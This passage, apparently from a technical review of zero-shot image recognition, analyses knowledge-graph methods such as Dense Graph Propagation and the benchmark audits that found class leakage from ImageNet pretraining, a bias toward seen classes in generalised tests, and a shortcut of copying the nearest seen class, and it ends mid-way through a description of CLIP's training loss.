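### Scrambling the graph and removing links

To find out how much the graph contributes, Wang and colleagues first used an uncorrected graph from NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a collection of facts that a program had gathered automatically, with some errors. The images came from a companion project, NEIL. The full NELL graph has about 1.7 million kinds of object, so they kept only paths of up to seven links between classes with images. Longer paths connected unrelated things, such as a jeep and a deer. The reduced graph had 14,612 nodes and 96,772 links. They trained on 616 of the 704 classes with images and tested on the other 88, none of which was among the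 1,000 ImageNet classes originally used to train the image network.

The graph network reached 10.8% top-1 accuracy on 12,000 images of the unseen classes, with only those classes allowed as answers. ConSE, which averages the word vectors of the most likely seen classes, reached 7.7%. Wang and colleagues give the gain as 3.6 points in their text, but the figures in their table differ by 3.1. The gap was wider for top-5 accuracy (33.7% against 15.7%) and top-10 accuracy (49.0% against 21.4%).

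Wang and colleagues then replaced the graph with two that held no information about how the classes relate. One, the "star", linked every class only to a central node, and the other had random links. Top-1 accuracy fell to 1.1% with the star and 1.0% with the random links. Guessing among 88 classes gives 1.1%, so the network clearly depends on having sensible links.

This control is weaker evidence for the value of the graph than it seems. The word vectors were still at the nodes, and ConSE gets 7.7% from word vectors without any graph, so the star and random graphs destroyed information that the network already had. The averaging may explain this. In a star graph, each layer averages every class's vector with that of the central node, which all classes share, and so halves the difference between any two classes. After six layers, only 1/64 of that difference is left, unless the learned weights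 restore it. A fairer control would remove all the links, so that each node uses only its own word vector.

When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted 5% to 10% of the links in a knowledge graph, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell steeply once they had deleted more than 30%. They attribute the tolerance to redundancy, since a graph with almost 97,000 links often has several routes between two related classes. Random deletion is a mild test, however, because errors in a real graph may be concentrated on rare or new classes, which have few links to begin with and for which zero-shot recognition is most needed.

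Wang and colleagues also compared the full graph with a smaller one containing only the links that NELL assigned a confidence above 0.999. The full graph did better, with 10.8% against 9.1%, and they conclude that a graph need not be clean. But the full graph also added 185 training classes, and the extra labelled images could account for some of the gain. ConSE, which does not use the graph, also improved, from 7.0% to 7.7%.

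The network might also have copied the classifier of a nearby seen class. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each predicted classifier to those of seen classes up to three links away, and found that they were quite different. For comparison, the learned classifiers for "spoon" and "wooden spoon" are 0.26 apart, and those for "wooden spoon" and the toy robot Optimus Prime are 0.78 apart. The differences Wang and colleagues found make exact copying unlikely, although an inaccurate copy would also differ from the original.

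### The step up to ImageNet

The main test used a WordNet graph of about 30,000 nodes, with the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition as seen classes. The unseen classes came from the rest of ImageNet, in three sets. "2-hops" has about 1,500 classes within two links of a seen class in the hierarchy, "3-hops" has about 7,800 within three links, and "All" has nearly 21,000.

The graph network had a large advantage in top-1 accuracy only on classes close to the seen ones. On the 2-hops set it reached 18.5%, compared with 12.5% for EXEM, the best earlier method, using the same image network. EXEM, which Changpinyo and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a class's word vector to predict the average of the class's image features. The two methods were almost level on 3-hops, at 3.8% and 3.6%, and the graph network was slightly behind on All, at 1.7% against 1.8%. With ResNet-50, a stronger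 image network, the graph network's results on the three sets rose to 19.8%, 4.1% and 1.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tried three sets of word vectors on the 2-hops classes. The graph network scored 18.5% with GloVe, 18.7% with FastText and 18.3% with vectors trained on Google News. A method that learns to map word vectors directly to image features, without a graph, scored 7.8%, 9.8% and 13.0% with the same sets. This comparison is their best evidence that the graph helps, because both methods are learned and use the same word vectors. It does not isolate the graph's effect, though, since the methods differ in other ways too. The graph network's scores varied little across the three sets, but all three are good, so the word vectors may still matter. Only a trial with random vectors at the nodes would show how well the network could do on the links alone.

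### Why repeated averaging can blur the classes

In the chain of horse, equine and zebra, the word vectors of horse and zebra differ by 1 in each coordinate. After one round of averaging they differ by 0.5, after two by 0.25 and after six by 0.016. In any connected graph, under some general conditions, enough rounds make all the vectors the same. Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues (2018) start from this effect, known as over-smoothing, in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning*. They point out that smoothing helps in the task for which Kipf and Welling designed graph convolution, since nodes of the same category should end up alike. It is harmful when every node needs its own classifier, because a classifier for zebras has to differ from one for horses.

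A network with few layers avoids the blurring caused by repeated averaging, but it cannot pass information between distant nodes. Dense Graph Propagation solves this by adding direct links from each class to all its ancestors and descendants in the hierarchy. In the first of its two layers, each node averages over its descendants, so "equine" collects information from "horse". In the second, each node averages over its ancestors, so "zebra" receives that information from "equine". "Mammal" and "animal" also pass information directly to "zebra", without intermediate nodes averaging it again.

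With direct links alone, a remote ancestor would count as much as a parent. Kampffmeyer and colleagues therefore give each distance a learned weight, shared across the graph. Each layer has five weights that add up to one, so the method adds only ten parameters in total. In the second layer, a node's own vector got the most weight (0.49), followed by its parents (0.32), ancestors two links away (0.10), those three links away (0.05) and all more distant ones (0.04).

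Accuracy fell slightly when the network used graph attention, a more flexible scheme that learns a separate weight for each pair of neighbours. In a network with one hidden layer, it dropped from 24.8% to 24.1% on the 2-hops set. Kampffmeyer and colleagues suspect overfitting, because only 1,000 nodes have a known classifier to learn from.

The last change is to fine-tune the image network. Kampffmeyer and colleagues fixed the predicted classifiers of the seen classes and trained the network a little further on images of those classes, so that its features suit the classifiers. Wang and colleagues had left the network unchanged and fitted the classifiers to its features. Fine-tuning uses no images of unseen classes.

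The table gives top-1 accuracy when only unseen classes are allowed as answers. The EXEM results come from an older image network than the others.

| Test set | Unseen classes | EXEM, no graph | Wang and colleagues | One hidden layer, fine-tuned | Dense Graph Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hops | about 1,500 | 12.5% | 19.8% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| 3-hops | about 7,800 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
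| All | about 21,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% |

Accuracy falls sharply from the first row to the last, but the number of candidates rises together with distance in the graph, so the fall does not show that knowledge transfers poorly to distant classes. A random guess is right once in 1,500 on the first set and once in 21,000 on the last. Dense Graph Propagation is about 400 times as accurate as guessing on 2-hops, 500 times on 3-hops and 600 times on All. These ratios do not show that distant classes are easier, since the larger sets also contain the nearby classes. Separating the effect of distance from that of candidate count would require testing distant classes with only 1,500 candidates, or nearby classes with all 21,000.

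The same method reached 77.3% on the ten unseen classes of Animals with Attributes 2, without using the attribute table. This was 6.6 points above Kampffmeyer and colleagues' reimplementation of the method of Wang and colleagues. High accuracy with ten candidates is little evidence of how well a system can choose among thousands. Accuracy on the 2-hops set drops from 26.6% to 10.3% when the seen classes are also allowed as answers.

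### Where the improvement came from

Kampffmeyer and colleagues published additional results with their paper, which show that the rise from 19.8% to 26.6% did not come mainly from better use of the graph. They rebuilt the earlier system, changed it in stages, and measured accuracy on the 2-hops set at each stage.

| System | Top-1 accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers, as Wang and colleagues reported it | 19.8% | |
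| The same, rebuilt | 21.4% | +1.6 |
| Trained for 3,000 passes instead of 300 | 23.5% | +2.1 |
| One hidden layer in place of the deep network | 24.6% | +1.1 |
| Plain averaging over neighbours | 24.8% | +0.2 |
| Fine-tuning of the image network | 26.2% | +1.4 |
| Direct links with distance weights | 26.6% | +0.4 |

More than half of the improvement comes from rebuilding the system and training it for longer. The shallower network accounts for 1.1 points and the new links for 0.4. The 0.4 is small but probably not due to chance, since results varied little across three training runs of each version. Before fine-tuning, the network with direct links was slightly behind the plain one, at 24.6% against 24.8%. The size of each gain also depends on the order of the changes. Even so, the table shows the risk of comparing a new method with the published figure for an old one, which may have had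 less training.

### The dispute over depth

Wang and colleagues had found that depth was essential. On the NELL graph, two layers gave 5.3%, four gave 8.2% and six gave 10.8%, and they attributed the rise to information being able to travel farther. Kampffmeyer and colleagues found that results fell slightly as layers were added. On the 2-hops set, without fine-tuning, one hidden layer gave 24.8%, two gave 24.2% and three gave 23.9%.

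Wang and colleagues used a hidden layer with 512 numbers per node in their two-layer network and up to 2,048 in their deeper networks, so either the extra depth or the extra width could have raised the accuracy. Kampffmeyer and colleagues kept every hidden layer at 2,048, which makes their result better evidence on depth alone. The effect they found was small, at 0.9 points, and they did not go as far as six layers in that test.

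The graphs also differed, and this may matter more. In the NELL graph, only about one node in twenty has images, and Wang and colleagues deliberately kept paths of up to seven links, so a two-layer network may often fail to connect an unseen class with any seen one. Every class in the 2-hops set is by definition within two links of a seen class, so two rounds of averaging are enough to reach it. Each finding could therefore be right for its own graph. Settling this would require varying the depth at a fixed width on the NELL graph, or on ImageNet classes far from any seen one.

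Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Enhanced Knowledge Graph for Large-Scale Zero-Shot Learning*, tried to keep the network deep while avoiding the blurring. They added shortcuts that carry each node's vector past two or three layers and add it to the result, so that averaging cannot erase it completely. Their best version reached 24.2% on the 2-hops set with ResNet-50 and the WordNet graph. They credit reduced smoothing for the 4.4-point gain over the 19.8% that Wang and colleagues published, but the gain is only 2.8 points over the rebuilt version, which had the same 300 training passes. Their result is also slightly below the 24.8% of the network with one hidden layer, although that network had ten times as many training passes. The shortcuts seem to repair most of the damage that depth does on this task, but these results don't show that the depth was useful.

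### Richer graphs

WordNet does not cover every new class, and experts have to add those it lacks. Wei and colleagues addressed this by linking each class to the classes with the most similar word vectors, in addition to its WordNet relatives. The best setting allowed only two such links per class. The practical advantage is that a class missing from WordNet can enter the graph through its name, but the gain in accuracy was slight. With ResNet-50, the enriched graph raised the 2-hops result from 24.2% to 24.5%. Their main reported result, 26.7%, comes from a stronger image network.

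Commonsense graphs contain many more types of relation than WordNet. The best known is ConceptNet, which has about 34 million links according to *Improving Zero Shot Learning Baselines with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020). The paper's method keeps the part of ConceptNet around the class names and trains a graph network to compress it into one vector per class. Existing zero-shot methods then use these vectors in place of attributes or word vectors.

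Nayak and Bach (2020), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Common Sense Knowledge Graphs*, build the classifier directly from ConceptNet. They argue that the earlier networks do not suit such a graph, because Wang and colleagues' network needs the whole graph during training, which takes a lot of computation with millions of links, and Dense Graph Propagation needs a hierarchy of parents and children. Nayak and Bach instead sample each class's neighbourhood by simulating random walks from the class and keeping the nodes reached most often. They also replace averaging with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can respond to combinations of neighbours. The trained network also works on graphs it was not trained on, so a user can add a class without retraining.

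The order of the neighbours does not affect this network's output. An alternative that reads the neighbours as a sequence was less reliable. When Nayak and Bach gave it the same image from the animal dataset ten times with the neighbours in different orders, its answers were inconsistent 16% of the time.

Nayak and Bach report better results than WordNet-based methods on five of six benchmarks, three of which involve classifying text rather than images. Their method was ahead on the full ImageNet set and competitive, but not ahead, on Animals with Attributes 2. It used ConceptNet with a transformer, while the methods it was compared with used WordNet with simpler averaging. Either change could explain an improvement, so the results are stronger evidence for the whole system than for commonsense knowledge alone.

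Graphs can also hold descriptions. In *Recognizing Unseen Objects via Multimodal Intensive Knowledge Graph Propagation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) take each class's dictionary definition from WordNet, extract phrases such as "white stripes", and group phrases with similar meanings. For each group, the image network learns which regions of a picture to attend to, and a separate graph network predicts a classifier for those regions. The aim is to recover some of the detail of an attribute table without anyone having to fill one in.

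The top-1 results on the three ImageNet sets were 26.4%, 7.3% and 3.7%, compared with 26.6%, 6.3% and 3.0% for Dense Graph Propagation. The descriptions brought no gain on the nearest classes and about one point or less on the larger sets. Without either of its two rounds of fine-tuning on seen classes, the system's score on the All set fell from 3.7% to 2.3%, below the 2.6% of Dense Graph Propagation without fine-tuning. The best 2-hops result in the comparison by Wu and colleagues is 28.4%, from GPCL, which combines several types of relation, so five years of work on these graphs had added less than two points to Dense Graph Propagation's 26.6%.

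### Graphs joined to vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP have led researchers to use knowledge graphs for new tasks. A phrase encoder already uses much of the information that earlier systems had to take from a graph, and a model trained on web captions may already recognize many of the classes.

A knowledge graph can be used to decide which training images to collect. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a method that looks up entities from a knowledge graph in an image search engine. This produced 33 million images with 45 million captions, and a single machine with eight graphics processors trained a CLIP model on them from scratch in 55 hours. The model was more accurate on animals and plants than models with far more parameters or training data. Because the method supplies pictures of the classes beforehand,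 it does not test whether a graph can transfer knowledge from classes with pictures to classes without them.

Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild*, come closer to that question. Their system, KnowCoL, matches an image and a short question, such as "which species of insect is this?", to an entry in Wikidata, the knowledge graph that belongs to the same family of projects as Wikipedia. It keeps CLIP's image and text networks fixed and trains small additional layers on top. Every entry also gets a vector of its own, and three losses shape the space during training:

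- The vector for an image and its question should lie close to the vector of the right entry.
- The entry's vector should lie close to the encoded text and picture from its Wikipedia article.
- For every fact in the graph, the vector of the first entry plus the vector of the relation should point in the same direction as the vector of the second entry. "London Eye" plus "instance of" should lead to "wheel".

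To name an image, the system compares the encoded image and question with the encoded Wikipedia text and picture of every candidate and picks the closest. No information passes along the graph's links at this stage, so the graph affects the answer only through what the additional layers learned from it in training.

The test covered 7,533 entries that were absent from the benchmark's training data. The smallest KnowCoL model named 29.1% of them correctly. CLIP, with an image network of the same size, named 4.9%, and the best earlier system named 18.6% with 35 times as many parameters as the KnowCoL model. Zhou and colleagues take the gap to CLIP as evidence for the value of external knowledge. But KnowCoL also had millions of training examples from the benchmark, along with Wikipedia's texts and pictures, so the gap does not show how much the graph contributed.

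In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, accuracy on unseen entries was 27.9% without the Wikipedia pictures. This figure is more relevant to zero-shot recognition, since a picture of an entry is in effect a labelled example of it. When they also removed the three relations that make up the hierarchy ("instance of", "subclass of" and "parent taxon"), accuracy fell to 25.3% on unseen entries and by only 0.4 points on seen entries. The hierarchy therefore added 2.6 points on unseen entries, where it should help most because they have no training images.

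This suggests that a graph can still make a vision-language model more accurate. The gain is modest, probably because the text already contains many of the same facts. For example, the Wikipedia article on the mountain hare begins by calling it a species of hare, and the "parent taxon" link records the same fact. The estimate comes from one benchmark and one model size, and Zhou and colleagues give no spread across training runs. It also measures only the hierarchy's contribution, since other relations, such as habitat or manufacturer, apparently stayed in the graph. The graph's total contribution could be larger, and a run with the graph loss switched off and everything else unchanged would measure it.

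## What audits of the benchmarks found

Most work on zero-shot recognition, including the experiments with knowledge graphs, compares methods on a few public test sets, so a fault in one set can distort many results. Between 2016 and 2019, three groups of researchers examined the test sets. Some of the faults they found make recognisers look better than they are, and others make them look worse.

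### Test classes that were not unseen

Nearly all the recognisers described so far rely on an image network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition. Xian and colleagues argue that this pretraining is part of the training. A class with images among those 1,000 is therefore not unseen, even if the zero-shot method itself never receives a label for it.

A comparison of the test classes in four attribute datasets with the ImageNet class list found overlap in all four. Six of the ten test classes in Animals with Attributes were on the list: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. Seven of the twelve in aPascal-aYahoo were also on it, including zebra. The overlap was smaller in the scene dataset (six of 72) and the bird dataset (one of 50, the indigo bunting).

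All the methods were more accurate on test classes that overlapped with the network's training classes than on the others. A network trained to tell leopards from 999 other classes already has features that pick out leopards. The zero-shot method then only has to link those features to the description of a leopard, which is much easier than recognising an animal for which the network has no such features.

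Xian and colleagues then made new splits with the same numbers of seen and unseen classes, but with no test class from the ImageNet list. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the old and new splits in the conventional test. ALE is the method of Akata and colleagues, and SAE is a semantic autoencoder, which maps image features to attributes from which it can also reconstruct the features.

| Method | Animals with Attributes, old and new | Birds, old and new | aPascal-aYahoo, old and new |
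|---|---|---|---|
| ConSE | 63.6%, 45.6% | 36.7%, 34.3% | 25.9%, 26.9% |
| DeViSE | 72.9%, 54.2% | 53.2%, 52.0% | 35.4%, 39.8% |
| ESZSL | 74.7%, 58.2% | 55.1%, 53.9% | 34.4%, 38.3% |
| ALE | 78.6%, 59.9% | 53.2%, 54.9% | 30.9%, 39.7% |
| SAE | 80.6%, 53.0% | 33.4%, 33.3% | 8.3%, 8.3% |

On the animals, all thirteen methods in the longer version of the study lost between 9 and 28 points, and SAE dropped from first place to ninth. Xian and colleagues also collected new photographs of the same 50 animals, published as Animals with Attributes 2. Scores fell similarly there (from 80.3% to 62.5% for ALE), so the drop does not depend on one set of photographs.

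It is less clear how much of the drop comes from leakage, because the new splits also changed which classes the methods had to recognise. The new animal classes, which include the horse and the dolphin, may be harder to tell apart. The aPascal-aYahoo results show that the choice of classes matters, since nine of the thirteen methods did better on the new split even though more than half of the old test classes were on the ImageNet list. The bird results do fit the leakage explanation, because only one class overlapped and accuracy hardly changed. Measuring leakage alone would require keeping the same test classes and retraining the image network without them.

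Xian and colleagues found other reasons why published figures were not comparable. ESZSL's published result on scenes came from a test with 10 classes instead of the standard 72. Its accuracy was 64.3% on that easier test and 57.3% with 72 classes. Another method used image features from a network trained on a dataset of places that included some of the scene test classes. Some studies averaged accuracy over images and others over classes. Averaging over images favours methods that do well on the classes with the most images, and it raised SAE's score on the animals from 82.0% to 84.7%.

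### Letting seen classes compete

The figures above all come from conventional tests. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) tested several methods in the generalised setting. They set aside 20% of the images of each seen class, mixed them with the images of unseen classes, and allowed every class as an answer.

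Accuracy on unseen classes fell sharply in the generalised test. SynC builds the classifier for an unseen class by combining learned base classifiers. On Animals with Attributes, one version of SynC correctly named 70.1% of the images of unseen classes in the conventional test and 0.3% in the generalised test. ConSE fell from 63.7% to 9.5%, and Direct Attribute Prediction from 51.1% to 2.4%. Accuracy on seen classes hardly changed, so the recognisers were giving almost every image the name of a seen class.

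Chao and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. The horse classifier learns from photographs of horses as positive examples and photographs of other seen classes as negative ones. None of the negative examples are zebras, so nothing in training lowers its score on a zebra. The zebra classifier is built only from a description, with no zebra photographs to raise its score.

A single figure for the generalised test has to reflect both kinds of image. If *s* is the accuracy on images of seen classes and *u* the accuracy on images of unseen classes, the usual choice is their harmonic mean:

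*H* = 2*su* / (*s* + *u*)

Xian and colleagues adopted the harmonic mean because an ordinary average can hide a complete failure on either seen or unseen classes. On their new animal split, ConSE reached 88.6% on seen classes and 0.4% on unseen ones, which gives an ordinary average of 44.5% but a harmonic mean of 0.8%. ALE scored 76.1% and 16.8%, and its harmonic mean of 27.5% was the highest among the methods in the first version of the study. Methods that learn a direct mapping between images and descriptions, such as ALE and DeViSE, generally did better on unseen classes than ConSE and Direct Attribute Prediction, which first apply a separate set of classifiers.

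The harmonic mean gives the two accuracies equal weight, which may not suit a given use. A camera trap that photographs a new species once a year needs a different balance from a catalogue where most products are new.

### Correcting the bias, and its price

Chao and colleagues proposed calibrated stacking, which subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score of every seen class before choosing the class with the highest score. For example, if horse is a seen class and zebra an unseen one, a photograph of a zebra might score 0.80 for horse and 0.65 for zebra. With γ = 0.2, the horse score drops to 0.60 and the recogniser answers "zebra". A clear photograph of a horse that scores 0.90 for horse and 0.50 for zebra keeps its correct label, but a less clear one that scores 0.75 and 0.60 is now mislabelled as a zebra.

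The correction works to the extent that the horse score exceeds the zebra score by less on photographs of zebras than on photographs of horses. If the gap is the same on both, no value of γ can separate the two sets of photographs. A very large γ rules out all seen classes and turns the test back into a conventional one. One can also read γ as an assumption about how likely an image is to show an unseen class, so the best value depends on where the system is used.

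Each value of γ gives a different pair of accuracies, so Chao and colleagues plot all the pairs as a curve and report the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect recogniser. On the animal images, the better version of SynC had an area of 0.583. The same recogniser's area was at most 0.424 when a separate novelty detector first decided whether each image showed a seen or an unseen class. The area is a fairer basis for comparing methods than accuracy at a single γ, but a user still has to choose one γ without labelled images of the unseen classes.

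They used the same measure to estimate how much poor class descriptions reduce performance. They took 2,000 ImageNet classes, half of them seen, and replaced each class's word vector with the average features of its images. This shows what a recogniser could do with a much better description, although it is no longer zero-shot recognition because it uses images of the unseen classes.

| Description of each class | Area under the curve (top-1) |
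|---|---|
| Word vector | 0.04 |
| Features of 1 image | 0.08 |
| Average features of 10 images | 0.20 |
| Average features of all training images | 0.25 |
| Ordinary classifier trained on labelled images of all 2,000 classes | 0.35 |

Better descriptions closed about two thirds of the gap between the zero-shot recogniser and the ordinary classifier. Even a single photograph was a better description than the word vector, so a word vector alone is a poor choice when a picture of each new class is available.

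A different remedy is to generate the missing training data. In *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), Mishra, Reddy and colleagues trained a network to produce image features that fit a given list of attributes. They generated about 300 sets of features for each class and trained an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier still favoured the seen classes when they used real features for those classes and generated ones for the unseen classes, so they used generated features for both.

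Mishra and colleagues' method raised the harmonic mean on Animals with Attributes 2 to 51.2%, from 27.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On birds and scenes the gain was less than half a point. The large gain on the animals probably overstates the improvement in recognition, because the earlier methods did not correct for the bias toward seen classes. In the conventional test, which that bias does not affect, the gain on the same animals was about three points. On the original animal dataset, their method scored 85.8% with the old split and 71.4% with the new split. They regard the higher figure as inconclusive because of the overlap with ImageNet.

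The graph networks have the same problem on ImageNet, where Dense Graph Propagation fell from 26.6% to 10.3% on the 2-hops set. In the ConSE results that Kampffmeyer and colleagues list for the same set, seen classes often rank just ahead of the right class. With seen classes allowed, ConSE ranked the right class first for 0.1% of the images but had it among the first two for 11.2%.

Accuracy also falls on the seen classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 network, choosing only among the 1,000 seen classes, classified 75.1% of their images correctly. Dense Graph Propagation classified 54.6% correctly when the unseen classes of the 2-hops set were also allowed. The fall comes partly from the extra labels and partly from the graph method's replacing the classifiers learned from images with ones predicted from the graph. Kampffmeyer and colleagues did not report the new classifiers' accuracy when choosing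 among the seen classes alone, which would separate the two causes.

By a rough calculation from these figures, if nine in ten images show seen classes, Dense Graph Propagation is right about 50% of the time overall. The ordinary network, which cannot name any unseen class, is right about 68% of the time. The graph method is right more often only when more than two thirds of the images show unseen classes. Being able to name new classes can therefore reduce the total number of correct answers, although calibrated stacking could shift the two-thirds threshold, and a user may care more about a rare class than a common one.

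The choice of test can change which method looks better. In the conventional test, Dense Graph Propagation was slightly ahead of the simpler network with one hidden layer. When all classes were allowed as answers, the simpler network did better, with a harmonic mean of 19.2% (49.1% on seen classes and 11.9% on unseen classes) compared with 17.3% for Dense Graph Propagation.

### Correct answers that count as errors

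In *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) traced a separate problem with the ImageNet figures to the choice of test classes. Because the classes come from WordNet, the test sets include both general concepts and their subtypes, such as "raptor" and "cathartid" (a New World vulture).

The test counts an error when a recogniser labels a photograph of a cathartid "raptor", although the answer is true. It also counts an error when the recogniser labels a photograph from the raptor class "cathartid", which may be true or false depending on the bird. Settling such cases would require labelling the photographs in more detail.

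Hascoet and colleagues therefore calculated a range. A graph convolutional network had a reported accuracy of 21.8% on the 2-hops set. Counting answers that named a parent class as correct raises this to 27.8%, and counting those that named a child class raises it to 40.4%. The true figure lies between 27.8% and 40.4%. A parent class is less informative than the exact label, so whether 27.8% is a better minimum than 21.8% depends on how specific an answer the user needs.

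The overlap has a larger effect in the generalised test, which allows seen classes as answers, because every class in the 2-hops set is a parent or child of a seen class. (Hascoet and colleagues found that these classes are one link from a seen class, not two, and call the set "1-hop".) A recogniser tends to label a cathartid "vulture", a seen class that describes it correctly, and is marked wrong. A linear method had a reported accuracy of 1.9% on this test, but its true accuracy was between 16.0% and 41.1%.

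This changes what some of the drops in accuracy described above mean. The graph network's reported accuracy fell from 21.8% in the conventional test to 10.3% in the generalised one, which adds the seen classes. But the share of its answers that were either exact or named a parent or child of the correct class rose from 40.4% to 44.5%, so definitely wrong answers became slightly rarer. On the 2-hops set, the preference for seen classes seems to lead mostly to related labels. Related labels cannot explain the collapse on Animals with Attributes, where the classes are distinct kinds of animal and a zebra labelled "horse" is wrong.

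However, overlapping labels explain little of the low accuracy on the largest set. The graph network's reported accuracy was 1.8% with all of the nearly 21,000 unseen classes as candidates. Counting every answer that named a parent or child of the correct class as correct would raise it only to 5.4%.

### Rare names, ambiguous names and unclear pictures

The quality of a word vector depends on the text used to train it. Hascoet and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name appears in the English Wikipedia and found that about a third appear fewer than 50 times. They sorted the classes by name frequency, formed test sets of 100 classes, and measured accuracy on each set. The correlation between accuracy and average word frequency was 0.89 for the linear method and 0.74 for the graph network, which also uses the links in WordNet. Even on the rarest names, accuracy stayed well above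 the 1% expected from guessing.

These are correlations between averages of 100 classes. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual classes, so a single name's frequency would predict accuracy on its class less well. Classes with rare names may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. Many of them are animal species that look much like their relatives.

Ambiguous names are also common. Hascoet and colleagues report that 38% of ImageNet classes share a name with another class. "Cairn" can mean a pile of stones or a breed of dog, so the two classes have the same word vector. The vector's nearest neighbours are words for stones and monuments, so the dog class in effect has the wrong description.

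To identify the main meaning of a name automatically, they compared its word vector with the average vector of the concepts above and below each meaning in WordNet. For "queen", the cosine similarity was 0.23 for the aristocrat and −0.04 for the chess piece, so they kept the aristocrat. Accuracy was much higher on test sets of main meanings than on test sets of secondary ones.

Some classes are hard to picture. ImageNet's classes for "amoralist" and "continental divide", for example, have eight images each. Xian and colleagues noticed that accuracy is lower on classes with few images and suggested that these are the most specific classes. But Hascoet and colleagues found no clear relation between a class's number of images and how specific it is. Bird species and dog breeds often have many images, while vague concepts such as "covering" have few, probably because the people labelling the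 images could not agree on them.

Removing ambiguous images, unsuitable names and overlapping labels lowered the linear method's error from 86% to 61% in the conventional test, and the graph network's error from 90% to 47% in the generalised test. The lower figures are the right ones for judging how well a method uses a good description. They are too optimistic for someone who wants to recognise newly described beetles, whose names will be rare and whose photographs may be unclear.

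### Copying the nearest seen class

The faults in names, images and labels make recognisers look worse than they are, but the choice of unseen classes in the ImageNet test makes them look better. In an example from Hascoet and colleagues, the seen classes are horse and TV monitor, and the unseen classes are zebra and laptop. An ordinary classifier will label most zebras "horse" and most laptops "TV monitor". If its "horse" label is changed to "zebra" and its "TV monitor" label to "laptop", it passes the zero-shot test without using the stripes or keyboards that distinguish the unseen classes from the seen ones.

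The trick works because each unseen class is close to one seen class and far from the other unseen class. Hascoet and colleagues measure this with a structural ratio. For an unseen class *c*,

*r*(*c*) = distance from *c* to the nearest seen class / distance from *c* to the nearest other unseen class

where distance is the number of links on the shortest path in WordNet. The ratio for a whole test is the average over its unseen classes. In the example, the zebra is two links from the horse and four from the laptop, and the laptop is likewise two links from the TV monitor, so the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio means that copying the nearest seen class is likely to succeed. The 2-hops set has a ratio of 0.55.

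To test this, they gave every unseen class the description of its nearest seen class, plus a little random noise so that two classes with the same nearest neighbour would not have identical descriptions. They used ESZSL, the linear method of Romera-Paredes and Torr, for the rest of the recogniser. Although these descriptions contain no information about how an unseen class differs from its neighbour, this trivial method reached 20.3% on the 2-hops set. That was slightly above the 19.8% that Wang and colleagues reported for their graph network in 2018, and only the later graph networks did better.

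Hascoet and colleagues then built a new test of 500 unseen classes, chosen to maximise the structural ratio and avoid overlap with one another or with the seen classes. They kept only classes with common names and many images, and removed some by hand, such as brands recognisable only by reading the label. The table compares top-1 accuracy on the two tests, and the last column gives the harmonic mean when seen classes are also allowed as answers.

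| Method | 2-hops set | New test | New test, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest seen class | 20.3% | 1.2% | 0% |
| ConSE | 7.6% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| DeViSE | 5.3% | 11.2% | 7.9% |
| ESZSL with word vectors | 6.4% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Six-layer graph network of Wang and colleagues | 19.8% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Dense Graph Propagation | 26.6% | 14.1% | 4.9% |

The new test has about a third as many candidates as the old one, so the order of the methods is more informative than the change in any one score. Copying drops from near the top to the bottom. The six-layer graph network falls behind all three methods that use word vectors without a graph. Dense Graph Propagation still leads, but it beats ESZSL by only 0.6 points, and DeViSE has the best harmonic mean.

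The old advantage of the graph networks was probably smaller than the first column suggests. The column's figures for ConSE, DeViSE and ESZSL come from the study by Xian and colleagues, and when Hascoet and colleagues ran the linear method themselves on the 2-hops set, it reached 14.7%. Even with this higher figure, the linear method's gap to Dense Graph Propagation shrinks from about 12 points to less than one. In another experiment with many sets of 100 classes, the graph network was about level with copying where the structural ratio was low, and its accuracy approached that of the linear method as the ratio rose. Hascoet and colleagues conclude that graph networks succeed mainly because unseen classes are close to seen ones in WordNet. The two experiments support this well, at least for the networks tested.

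The new test is also biased, because it includes only images that an ordinary classifier, trained with labels, had recognised correctly. This is reasonable for comparing zero-shot methods, since it removes pictures that no method could be expected to name, but accuracy on unselected photographs would be lower.

It is less clear whether the methods that do well on the new test combine features, as a person does when recognising a zebra from "horse" and "stripes". Hascoet and colleagues suggest that they do, because copying no longer works on this test and accuracy is still far above the 0.2% expected from guessing. But a method can also do better than copying one seen class by blending several whole classes. ConSE does this, with no separate representation of stripes or hooves, and reaches 10.7%. A stricter test would use several unseen classes that share the same nearest seen class and differ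 only in features that other seen classes show, such as a striped, a spotted and a plain relative of the horse. Copying would give the same answer for all three, and blending whole classes would work only if it happened to carry over the right feature.

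## What studies of pretraining data show about "unseen" classes

Xian and colleagues could check for leakage against a list of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vision-language models have no such list, so researchers have counted how often classes appear in the training data, and have removed parts of the data and retrained the models.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Most of this research concerns OpenAI's CLIP and similar public models. Radford and colleagues built CLIP's training set of 400 million image-text pairs by looking for web images whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, with up to 20,000 images per term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and all WordNet concepts, and therefore every ImageNet class.

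CLIP's image and text networks, called encoders, both start with random weights. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine between every image and every caption. Of these roughly one billion combinations, only 32,768 are true pairs. The loss on image *i* is

loss(*i*) = −log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) ]

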